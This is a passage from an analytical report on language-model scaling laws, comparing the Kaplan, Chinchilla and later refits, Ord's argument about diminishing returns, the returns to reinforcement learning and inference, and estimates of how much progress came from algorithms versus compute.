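Another method fixed nine compute budgets in advance. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more text so that every run used the same amount of compute. Plotting loss against model size produced a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom, because models that were too small lacked capacity and those that were too large were trained on too little text.

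The remaining method fitted a single formula to all the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, calculus can be used to find the N and D that give the lowest predicted loss for any compute budget.

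The first two methods showed the best model size growing as C^0.50 and C^0.49, and the formula gave C^0.46. All three results mean that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also roughly double its training data. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula then predicts the following losses:

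| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited size adds only 0.052 to its loss, so making it larger could hardly have helped. Most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.031, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.088.

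Chinchilla did beat Gopher on almost every test. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Each model used almost 200 times the compute of the largest of the nine fixed budgets, so the prediction held far outside the range of those experiments. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a newer rule for adjusting parameters, which improved its results, and a slightly different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model trained on more text is more likely to have seen some of the test material, so they put more weight on tests such as MMLU than on text prediction.

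People usually count Chinchilla as a success for scaling, but it also fits this report's definition of an insight, because a better split of the same compute budget between model size and training data produced a better model.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. The first concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and a model reaches its best loss only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, which distorted the estimated value of data. The second reason is that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relation between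 compute and the best model size bends slightly at larger scales.

The studies also counted parameters and compute differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, and the computation that turns the model's output back into tokens, because this made their trends cleaner. The omission hardly matters for large models, but for a network with 2 layers and a width of 128, one of the shapes they trained, their formula includes about 0.4 million parameters and excludes about 6.4 million for the vocabulary.

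In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then corrected its problems one at a time. They attributed the gap between it and Chinchilla's result to uncounted compute in the output layer, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and training settings that should have varied with model size. After these corrections, they got Chinchilla's answer. They also found that they didn't need to lower the learning rate carefully to get it, although Hoffmann and colleagues had offered that as the explanation for the gap.

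The 2022 study also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from its published plots and refitted the formula. The original constants fit the recovered data poorly and disagreed with the results of the study's other two methods. Hoffmann and colleagues had also given an implausibly narrow range for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455. The replicators calculated that a range this narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs.

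The refitted values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They predict a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which cuts Chinchilla's predicted advantage from about 0.057 to 0.026. Chinchilla's two penalties become nearly equal, at 0.082 for size and 0.075 for text, as expected for a well-balanced model. The original constants implied that Chinchilla was itself too large and that 40 billion parameters would have been better. The refit therefore supports the advice to increase model size and data together, but reduces the estimated benefit of following it.

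### Whether the exponents can change

The parameter exponent of 0.35 is much larger than the 0.076 of 2020, mostly because the later formula has a separate term for the irreducible loss. Its exponent describes only the part of the loss that can still shrink, while the 2020 exponent describes the whole loss. If a model has plenty of data, the refitted formula makes its total loss fall with an exponent of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at 1 billion, on either side of 0.076. The older curve was a reasonable approximation over the sizes the researchers had tried, though it would eventually have predicted a loss of zero.

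A 2026 proposal treats the exponents of the newer formula as something close to constants of nature for current language models. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive them from three features of how these models work:

- A language model's last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model becomes confident, the signal that tells it how to adjust its parameters fades. The loss due to incomplete training then falls with the cube root of training time, measured in steps weighted by the learning rate.
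- A model stores far more features of language than it has dimensions to hold them, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- Successive layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly average out. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 times the width squared times the number of layers. If a developer keeps the network's proportions fixed, width and depth each grow with the cube root of N, so the penalty for limited size falls as 1/N^(1/3). In ordinary training, where every step uses new text, the penalty for a limited amount of data, D, falls as 1/D^(1/3). The best split of compute, C, between size and data makes N and D both grow with the square root of C, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found. The avoidable part of the loss therefore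 falls as 1/C^(1/6).

Liu and Gore argue that better architectures or data change only the coefficients in these formulas (the numbers that correspond to A and B), not the exponents. Suppose a new method lowers the coefficient for compute by 10%. The old method would need (1/0.9)^6, or about 1.9, times as much compute to match it, whether the model is small or enormous. If they are right, every idea would be worth a fixed multiple of compute, and none would make the curve steeper.

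Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with model size. Both results can be right, because Liu and Gore's claim covers only the class of models that developers use now. They think better classes with different exponents may exist, and cite preliminary evidence. If so, common insights would shift the curve down by a constant factor, as the recent training method Muon appears to have done, while rare ones would change its slope.

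The evidence for fixed exponents is suggestive. Liu and Gore examined Pythia, a set of eight public models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When they fitted the exponent for training time in four of these models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, close to the predicted 1/3. The Pythia models cover too few widths and depths to test the other two predictions well, but the Chinchilla data and the newer Farseer models also fit the theory. Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training, which do not follow the pattern, because they say the theory applies only to large, well-trained models.

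Other recent measurements fit less well. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with up to 600 million parameters and found a data exponent of 0.435, with a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.47 that excludes one third. Their exponent for model size, 0.283, has a wider range that includes one third. Many theorists also still think that the exponents come from the statistics of language, and that models learn common patterns before rare ones. One such theory predicts a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches the early part of training. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could hold at different stages. They also say their hypothesis needs more verification, so the claim that ideas can improve only the coefficients is still a conjecture.

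### When text runs short

If model size and data have to grow together, large models need an enormous amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion needs about 216 trillion. Sutskever expects scaling of this kind to end because the supply of text is finite.

Liu and Gore question whether unique text is the real limit. In the experiments behind the scaling laws, every training step usually used new text, so the number of steps and the number of tokens rose together. The loss might have fallen because the models saw more text or because they took more steps. Liu and Gore theorize that the steps are responsible. If so, once a collection of text is good and varied enough, a developer could keep lowering the loss by training for longer, possibly on the same text.

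Experiments with repeated text give this idea limited support. Qin and colleagues trained small models on collections of 30 million to 30 billion tokens, then on up to 120 billion additional tokens that either repeated or paraphrased the same text. They extended the usual formula by replacing D with D + ηD′, where D′ is the number of additional tokens and η is the value of each one compared with a new token, from 0 (useless) to 1 (equally useful).

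They found that η is close to 1 at first and falls as repetition continues, so the total benefit approaches a ceiling. Their fitted values imply that for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of text, endless repetition is worth about four more collections of new text of the same size. Three extra passes through the text, or 36 billion tokens, are worth about 25 billion new ones. The ceiling is about 14 collections for a model with 30 million parameters and the same ratio of text to parameters. If the trend continues, it would be about 1.5 collections for a model with 7 billion parameters.

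The first few repetitions substitute well for new text, as Liu and Gore would expect. But the benefit of repetition has a ceiling, and Qin and colleagues found that its relative value falls as the amount of text per parameter rises. If training depended only on the number of steps, there would be no ceiling, and repetition should work best with large collections. This evidence suggests that unique text matters, and that it matters more for larger models.

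The figures for large models should be treated cautiously, because the experiments stopped at 600 million parameters. To test their formula, Qin and colleagues fitted it to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, and they considered this evidence that the formula transfers cleanly to larger models. But that error is larger than the 5% reduction in loss that the 2020 curve predicts from doubling a model's parameters.

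Paraphrasing had a higher ceiling than repetition for the smallest models but a lower one above about 190 million parameters. Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective at 7 billion parameters and above, but this is again an extrapolation. They also don't include the compute used to write the paraphrases in the training compute.

Results with synthetic text depend heavily on how researchers use it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 300 million parameters only 200 million tokens of real web text, but as much compute as it could use. Repeating the real text with carefully tuned settings gave a loss of 3.55. Another language model rewrote every document up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. Adding these versions lowered the loss on ordinary web text to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times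 as much real text. Further rewriting seemed unlikely to help much.

The team then joined all the versions of each document into one long text, with the original at the end. This raised the gain to 1.64 times without changing the generated text. In another approach, they split each document into pieces and inserted generated explanations of how one part led to the next, for a gain of 1.80 times. The advantage of these long documents over simple rewriting grew with the amount of generated text.

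The model that did the rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of its knowledge may have passed to the smaller model. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests and earlier work that this does not explain all of the gain, but they did not train a rewriting model on the same limited text. The experiment was also very small, and even its best result helped less than doubling the data would have.

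These studies make the division between scale and ideas less clear. A developer with plenty of text can turn extra compute into lower loss by using the same training method with a larger model and more data. But when text is scarce, that method soon stops producing gains, and further progress requires a better way of using the compute. Joining the rewritten documents is a small example, because it relied on the idea that related passages belong together rather than on new text.

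### How far the laws can predict

A scaling law describes one training recipe, so a developer who changes the architecture or the data has to fit the law again. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depend on how the text is divided into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. The same is true of the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69, Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82, Gundlach and colleagues at 1.9 and Qin and colleagues at 1.35. The first two estimates come from the same experiments, but the others use different text, so the four are not competing estimates of a single property of language.

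Predictions from scaling laws are safest close to the range of the experiments, but some extend much further than others. The 2020 curve correctly predicted the loss of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than any model used to fit it, but the same paper's advice on model size was badly wrong at that scale. The curve could still be accurate because loss changes very little near the best split of compute between parameters and data. By the refitted formula, Gopher had four times the optimal number of parameters, which raised its loss by only 0.026. A curve can therefore predict loss well even if the people who fitted it were wrong about the best way to train a model.

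The 2022 study has similar gaps. It had only two comparable training runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. The best model size also seemed to grow more slowly at high compute than a power law predicts, so Hoffmann and colleagues warned that their recommended models might still be too large. Their formula minimizes the compute used for training and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. A company that has to answer many requests is therefore often better off with a smaller model trained for longer than the formula recommends.

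The regularity also weakens when researchers replace ordinary text with test questions. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted the same kind of formula to the loss on the correct answers in nine benchmarks. The exponent for model size ranged from 0.16 to 2.0 and the exponent for data from 0.09 to 0.96, so any universality in text prediction does not carry over to individual tests. The formula's average error was about 8% for model sizes included in the fit and about 14% for sizes left out. These results are for loss, and using loss to predict the share of questions a model answers correctly introduces further complications.

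## The case that returns to scale diminish steeply

People who stress diminishing returns mostly accept the scaling laws. They object that, on the same curves, each further improvement requires many times more compute than the one before. This problem would remain even if developers never ran out of training text.

### The arithmetic of small exponents

In the scaling curve that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss falls in proportion to C^-0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute reduces loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20, because 1/0.05 is 20). By comparison, halving a survey's sampling error takes only four times as many respondents, because that error falls with an exponent of 0.5.

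The exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss, including the irreducible part. With the corrected constants for the Chinchilla data, and the best split between model size and text, the avoidable part of the loss falls with an exponent of about 0.18. The difference is large:

| Increase in compute | Share left of a loss that falls as C^-0.05 | Share left of a loss that falls as C^-0.18 |
|---|---|---|
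| 10 times | 89% | 66% |
| 100 times | 79% | 44% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 8% |

On the later fit, halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times the compute, far less than a million times, but little avoidable loss remains. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, so no amount of compute would halve the total. Ten times the compute would remove a third of the avoidable loss and lower the total to about 1.92, a fall of less than 3%.

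The avoidable part of the loss is the fairer measure of a training method, since no method could remove the rest. But researchers can only infer the irreducible loss from the shape of the curve, and the two Chinchilla fits give different values for it, so nobody knows exactly how much improvement is left.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, draws the most pessimistic conclusions from the older curve. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. The compute needed then grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, the parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord points out that those powers are rarely higher than 3.

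Returns look even worse when measured by benchmark scores. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published a chart of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The score rises in a straight line against a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. Ord compares this to brute-force search, in which a program tries every possible answer. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. Both were visibly better than their predecessors, but he argues that in any other field people would expect at least that much from 70 times the resources.

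Some of this depends on Ord's choice of measure. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3 raises the typical chance given to the right token from 1 in 403 to 1 in 20, so the millionfold increase in compute that "doubles accuracy" on Ord's definition also makes the right token 20 times as likely. Neither figure measures how useful the model is. The comparison with tractability is also loose, because tractability normally concerns how the compute required grows as a problem gets bigger, whereas a scaling law describes the compute required to do the same task better.

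Ord also thinks the Chinchilla results look worse for scaling, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a power law. But an irreducible loss would produce that bend by itself. Total loss flattens as it nears the irreducible level, even if the avoidable part keeps falling at the same rate, so the bend is not further evidence that the method scales badly.

His argument about ideas holds up better, and it matters more for the dispute between insight and scale. He uses Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. But he thinks better algorithms lower only the constant in front of the scaling law, so an improvement that required exponentially more compute before a year of algorithmic progress still requires it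 afterward.

If loss falls with compute as C^-0.05, an idea worth three times the compute reduces it by only about 5%. When capability is measured by that loss, ideas of this kind have the same diminishing returns as hardware, because they move the model along the same curve. The case for insight therefore depends on ideas that make the curve steeper or do something the curve does not describe.

Ord undersells ideas that lower the constant. He says that computer scientists would not call it great progress to keep lowering the constant of an exponential-time algorithm, but cutting it threefold every year reduces it by a factor of 243 in five years, which is as good for a developer as a budget 243 times larger. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM also suggests that some ideas change the scaling too.

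Ord still thinks more efficient ways of learning must exist, because people become generally intelligent without reading an entire internet of text. If someone found one with much stronger returns to scale, companies could immediately use it in the huge data centers already built for the inefficient methods, and he thinks this might cause a sudden jump in capability. Poor scaling today therefore doesn't rule out a jump later, and Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion from the human brain.

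### Linear progress from exponential spending

Ord resolves the paradox by arguing that progress can be impressive each year even if each dollar buys little of it. One commentator in an online debate extended this argument, claiming that AI improves roughly linearly over time because capability grows with the logarithm of resources, which themselves grow exponentially.

If a score S depends on compute C as S = a + b log₁₀ C, every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. If compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the score rises by a constant b log₁₀ g points a year. In Amodei's invented example, b is 20, so the score gains about 12 points a year if compute grows fourfold annually. To make the score accelerate, companies would have to keep raising the annual growth factor, from four to five and then to six.

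The logarithm also applies to gains from ideas. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by another factor of three each year, the score rises by about 22 points a year instead of 12, which is faster but still linear. Progress would accelerate only if the rate of discovery rose or new ideas changed b.

If this argument is right, progress will slow but not stop. Companies cannot raise their spending at the current rate forever, but chips will probably keep getting cheaper, so compute should keep growing, though more slowly. The commentator supposes that progress might drop to a third of its current speed sometime between 2029 and 2032. An improvement that recently took two and a half years would then take about eight. In Amodei's example, the yearly gain would fall from 12 points to 4, which corresponds to compute growing 1.6-fold a year. The commentator also thinks that logarithmic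 returns explain why AI so often seems about to plateau but doesn't.

Another participant objected that AI's impact, such as its economic value, is growing exponentially. The reply was that almost any successful technology grows exponentially while people are adopting it. That seems right as far as it goes, because revenue depends on how many customers have adopted a product as well as on how good it is. Rapid revenue growth therefore cannot establish that capability is growing exponentially.

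The weaker part of the argument is the claim that returns are logarithmic. The commentator admits that the argument isn't quantitative, and that the time horizon measured by the research group METR seems to grow at least exponentially. The avoidable loss isn't linear either. With an exponent of 0.18 and compute growing fourfold a year, it decays exponentially toward zero, shrinking by about 22% each year. "Linear" fairly describes many benchmark scores in the middle of their range, but it isn't a general law of capability.

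### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

By 2025, developers were adding compute to reinforcement learning and inference as well as pre-training. Inference compute is the compute a model uses to produce an answer, and a reasoning model can use a lot of it by writing out a long chain of steps before it replies.

A shortage of compute helps to explain the shift. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, companies did not have enough to scale up pre-training and also run the experiments and inference that made new models better. They also lacked enough compute in one location for a much larger training run. OpenAI could have waited another year to release a bigger GPT-5, but under market pressure it released a reasoning model with less pre-training than its predecessor. The decision shows that reasoning offered a better return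 at that moment, though larger pre-training runs may still have worked.

Ord has tried to estimate how well inference and reinforcement learning scale with compute, starting from the charts OpenAI published for o1. On AIME, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, but 100 times the reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At the reinforcement-learning slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, the successor to o1, shows a similar rise, from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

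To compare these with pre-training, Ord uses two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. His rough exchange rates are then:

| Use of compute | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Increase needed to match 100 times the pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 times | about 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |

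Ord connects the last row to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, a model is corrected on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback on whether its answer was right. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training.

The early gains were still cheap because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, the total cost rises by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached that point. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap scaling of reinforcement learning was nearly over.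 Companies would then have to rely on longer answers, which add to the cost each time someone uses the model.

One part of his estimate agrees with a separate figure. In his example, reinforcement learning let a model make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. By his exchange rate, 30 times the inference compute is worth about 10 times the training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also gives reasoning models a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. This agreement supports his estimate only modestly, since both figures may come from the same few models.

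The millionfold estimate is much shakier. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the range. Most of the evidence comes from one mathematics contest, and the final figure is the product of two rough conversions. Ord also cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from OpenAI's other changes when he compares o1 with o3, or o3 with GPT-5.

Controlled experiments give a more detailed picture. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to compare training recipes. They measured the share of held-out problems that a model solved and fitted an S-shaped curve:

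R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R is the model's pass rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R₀ is its pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, M is the compute at which it has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Many details of the recipe mainly changed how efficiently the model approached its ceiling, but some recipes had higher ceilings than others. For stable recipes, the team could extrapolate from smaller amounts of compute, and it successfully predicted the course of a 100,000-chip-hour run.

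If the curve runs from 0% to 100%, going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/B) times the compute. Ord's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a B of about 0.3, while a recipe with a B of 1 would need only 16 times the compute. His reading of the o1 chart may therefore describe OpenAI's recipe at the time better than reinforcement learning in general.

A model near its ceiling gains almost nothing from more training, which is worse than the logarithmic returns that Ord criticizes. But an idea that raises the ceiling can make possible scores that the old recipe would never reach with any amount of compute, so its compute-equivalent gain at those scores is undefined. This is a clear case of an idea doing more than lowering a constant, although it concerns performance on a set of problems after one stage of training, not AI as a whole.

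Critics of Ord's analysis point out that a company can let a model think for a long time, check which answers are correct, and train the next model to reach them more directly. The spending on long answers would then be partly an investment that need not be repeated with every use. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gain carries over, but the possibility makes it too early to accept Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

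### What the AI100 panel concluded

A panel of experts assesses AI every five years for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), and the third report appeared in November 2026. Smith (2026) lists twelve takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The first is that scaling produced the main advances in generative AI over the previous five years but is now running into limits on data and compute, and that the frontier is moving toward reasoning and inference compute.

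*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The study's panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

These are the judgments of a 12-person panel, and they concern supply and cost more than the slope of the scaling curve. A shortage of text would hold developers back even if returns to scale were excellent. Giving models more time to reason also uses compute, so the expected shift is only partly from scale to ideas. The panel does not predict a general slowdown. In the last takeaway on Smith's list, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects five more surprising years if that pace continues.

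### Whether the gains are worth the price

A common reply is that a small fall in loss can matter a great deal. Gwern illustrates this for text prediction with the example of pronouns. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly suggests that a relatively small improvement may "unlock" a valuable or dangerous ability.

In CSET's older projections for computer programming, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend, a $1 billion model would reach about 80%, and a $1 trillion model only 90%. But if a job needs ten correct programs in a row, and errors are independent, a model that gets 80% right completes the job 11% of the time, and one that gets 90% right completes it 35% of the time. More than tripling the success rate could be worth a lot of money, though it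 probably wouldn't justify a thousandfold increase in cost.

Nobody had to pay that much. By the time CSET published the projections, the record pass rates were already higher because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. CSET's figures support diminishing returns for a fixed method, but forecasts that assume the method stays fixed can be too pessimistic.

The reply about value addresses Ord's claim that tiny improvements in loss mean poor progress, but not his cost curve. Ord largely accepts the reply. He thinks the financial returns to AI might grow faster than its technical quality, perhaps fast enough to reward larger and larger investments. That would explain why the leaders of AI companies found the scaling laws exciting. They could infer from the laws that an enormous investment would probably work, and early training runs were so cheap that companies could make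 them thousands of times larger.

A second reply, to the prediction that progress must soon stall, is that resources have kept growing. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. AI revenue grew faster than investment. CSET had seen early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for ever-larger models, but this spending suggests that they did not weaken the demand for compute.

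But continued growth in resources is a premise of the argument for linear progress, so it cannot refute that argument. The growth also cannot last at its current rate. Over the first nine months of 2026, capital spending by the five companies equaled 2.3% of American GDP, though they spent some of it abroad. If that share kept growing by 118% a year, it would pass 100% in about five years. Financing is already tighter, since Understanding AI finds that all but Microsoft now spend more on capital than their operations bring in. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel judged that AI "is not yet paying its way". Rapid revenue growth doesn't contradict this, because revenue can grow faster than investment for years and still be smaller.

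## How much past progress came from ideas, data and compute

If methods had stayed fixed, developers could have made progress only through the steep increases in resources that Ord describes. According to the contribution thesis, most of the actual progress came from better methods. Testing this requires a way to measure how much the methods improved.

### Progress that compute does not explain

Researchers cannot observe the quality of a training method directly, so they compare models' performance with their training compute, estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the growth in output that labor and capital do not explain, which economists use to measure technological progress. In the simplest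 version, capability depends on A × T, where T is training compute and A is the efficiency of the method. If a model from 2022 matches one from 2019 with an eighth of the compute, A has doubled every year on average.

A residual contains everything the analyst left out, such as better data and any tricks that raise benchmark scores without making a model more useful, as well as errors in the compute estimates.

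Some analysts choose a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. This method can give absurd results when there are only a few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹²-fold progress a year, or about 240-million-fold. Other analysts fit one formula to many models, which gives steadier results but depends on the formula being right.

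### Estimates for images and text

The early evidence came from image recognition, because researchers had long used the same test, ImageNet. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months for 60% accuracy and every three weeks for 88%. Given enough compute, an early method can reach an easy target but might never reach a hard one, so measuring progress against a hard target makes ideas look responsible for almost all of it.

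Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to 124 models to avoid choosing a target. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. The logarithm of effective compute is a constant, plus 0.159 for each year since 2012, plus 0.154 times the logarithm of actual compute. One year of new ideas therefore helped about as much as multiplying compute by 2.8 (e^(0.159/0.154)). When they repeated the fit on resampled data, effective compute doubled every nine months on average, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months.

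Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to divide the credit for particular improvements. Each change's share depends on the order in which the changes are made. For example, if AlexNet gets modern compute and then modern algorithms, the algorithms get a different share of the credit than if they come first. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged the shares over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value.

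| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The estimated share of progress due to algorithms ranged from 25% to 71% across the pairs examined. Algorithms mattered more in the early years, and compute mattered more in the later ones.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for text. It analyzed hundreds of models and found that better methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from better methods at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

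Even on this generous estimate, ideas and data together supplied less than 40% of the growth in effective compute. They contributed a factor of 22,000, or 4.3 powers of ten, while training compute grew by about seven powers of ten. Moore's Law would have made chips only about 32 times better in ten years, but developers also spent far more on chips. The contribution thesis therefore looks right if "compute" means cheaper hardware, but wrong if it means all the compute that developers used.

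### How uncertain the estimates are

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Parker Whitfill questions one method of estimating algorithmic progress. Analysts estimate how much performance improves with extra data and how much it improves each year, then divide the yearly effect by the data effect. The result can be biased if developers who use a lot of data also differ from other developers in ways that affect performance.

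The error could go in either direction. If the companies with the most text also have the best algorithms, an analyst will credit the text with some of the algorithms' effect, and algorithmic progress will look too slow. But Whitfill's comparison with controlled experiments, in which researchers keep the algorithm fixed, suggests that estimates from historical data understate the value of extra text. The usual method divides by this value, so an estimate that is too low makes progress look too fast. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the method overstates the rate about ninefold.

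If that correction applied to the whole rate, the doubling time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and total progress would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold. That is hard to believe, since Patel and Han measured a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs alone between 2019 and 2025. Still, Whitfill's objection shows that the historical record alone is not enough to determine the rate.

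Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, concedes that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, the central estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold progress a year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Compounded over six years, that range becomes 64-fold to about 16-billion-fold.

Whether the contribution thesis is true depends on where in this range the actual rate falls. If training compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved tenfold, ideas and data contributed more than compute. If methods improved only twofold, ideas and data contributed one doubling for every two from compute.

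Ho thinks rapid progress is plausible partly because of cases like OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. That comparison suggests progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Yet he finds his own guess hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, even though the two designs are not very different.

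### What individual ideas were worth

Gundlach and colleagues instead measured the effects of the ideas directly. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a working system to see how much worse it gets. They tested versions of a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a chance of about 1 in 200.

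The individual gains were small:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (the function that each unit applies to its input) | 1.17 |
| Newer way of encoding the position of each token | 1.44 |
| Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of an older rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | less than 1.05 |

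The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to Transformer, gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain when they compared a modern Transformer directly with an LSTM. For four refinements made to the Transformer since 2017, they predicted a 3.55-fold gain and measured 1.33-fold.

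They suggest that parts of a system work best with other parts from the same period. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing one replacement at a time would exaggerate the value of each improvement. The same problem affects Amodei's description of many small gains. Four improvements that are each worth 1.2 times the compute may not be worth twice the compute when combined.

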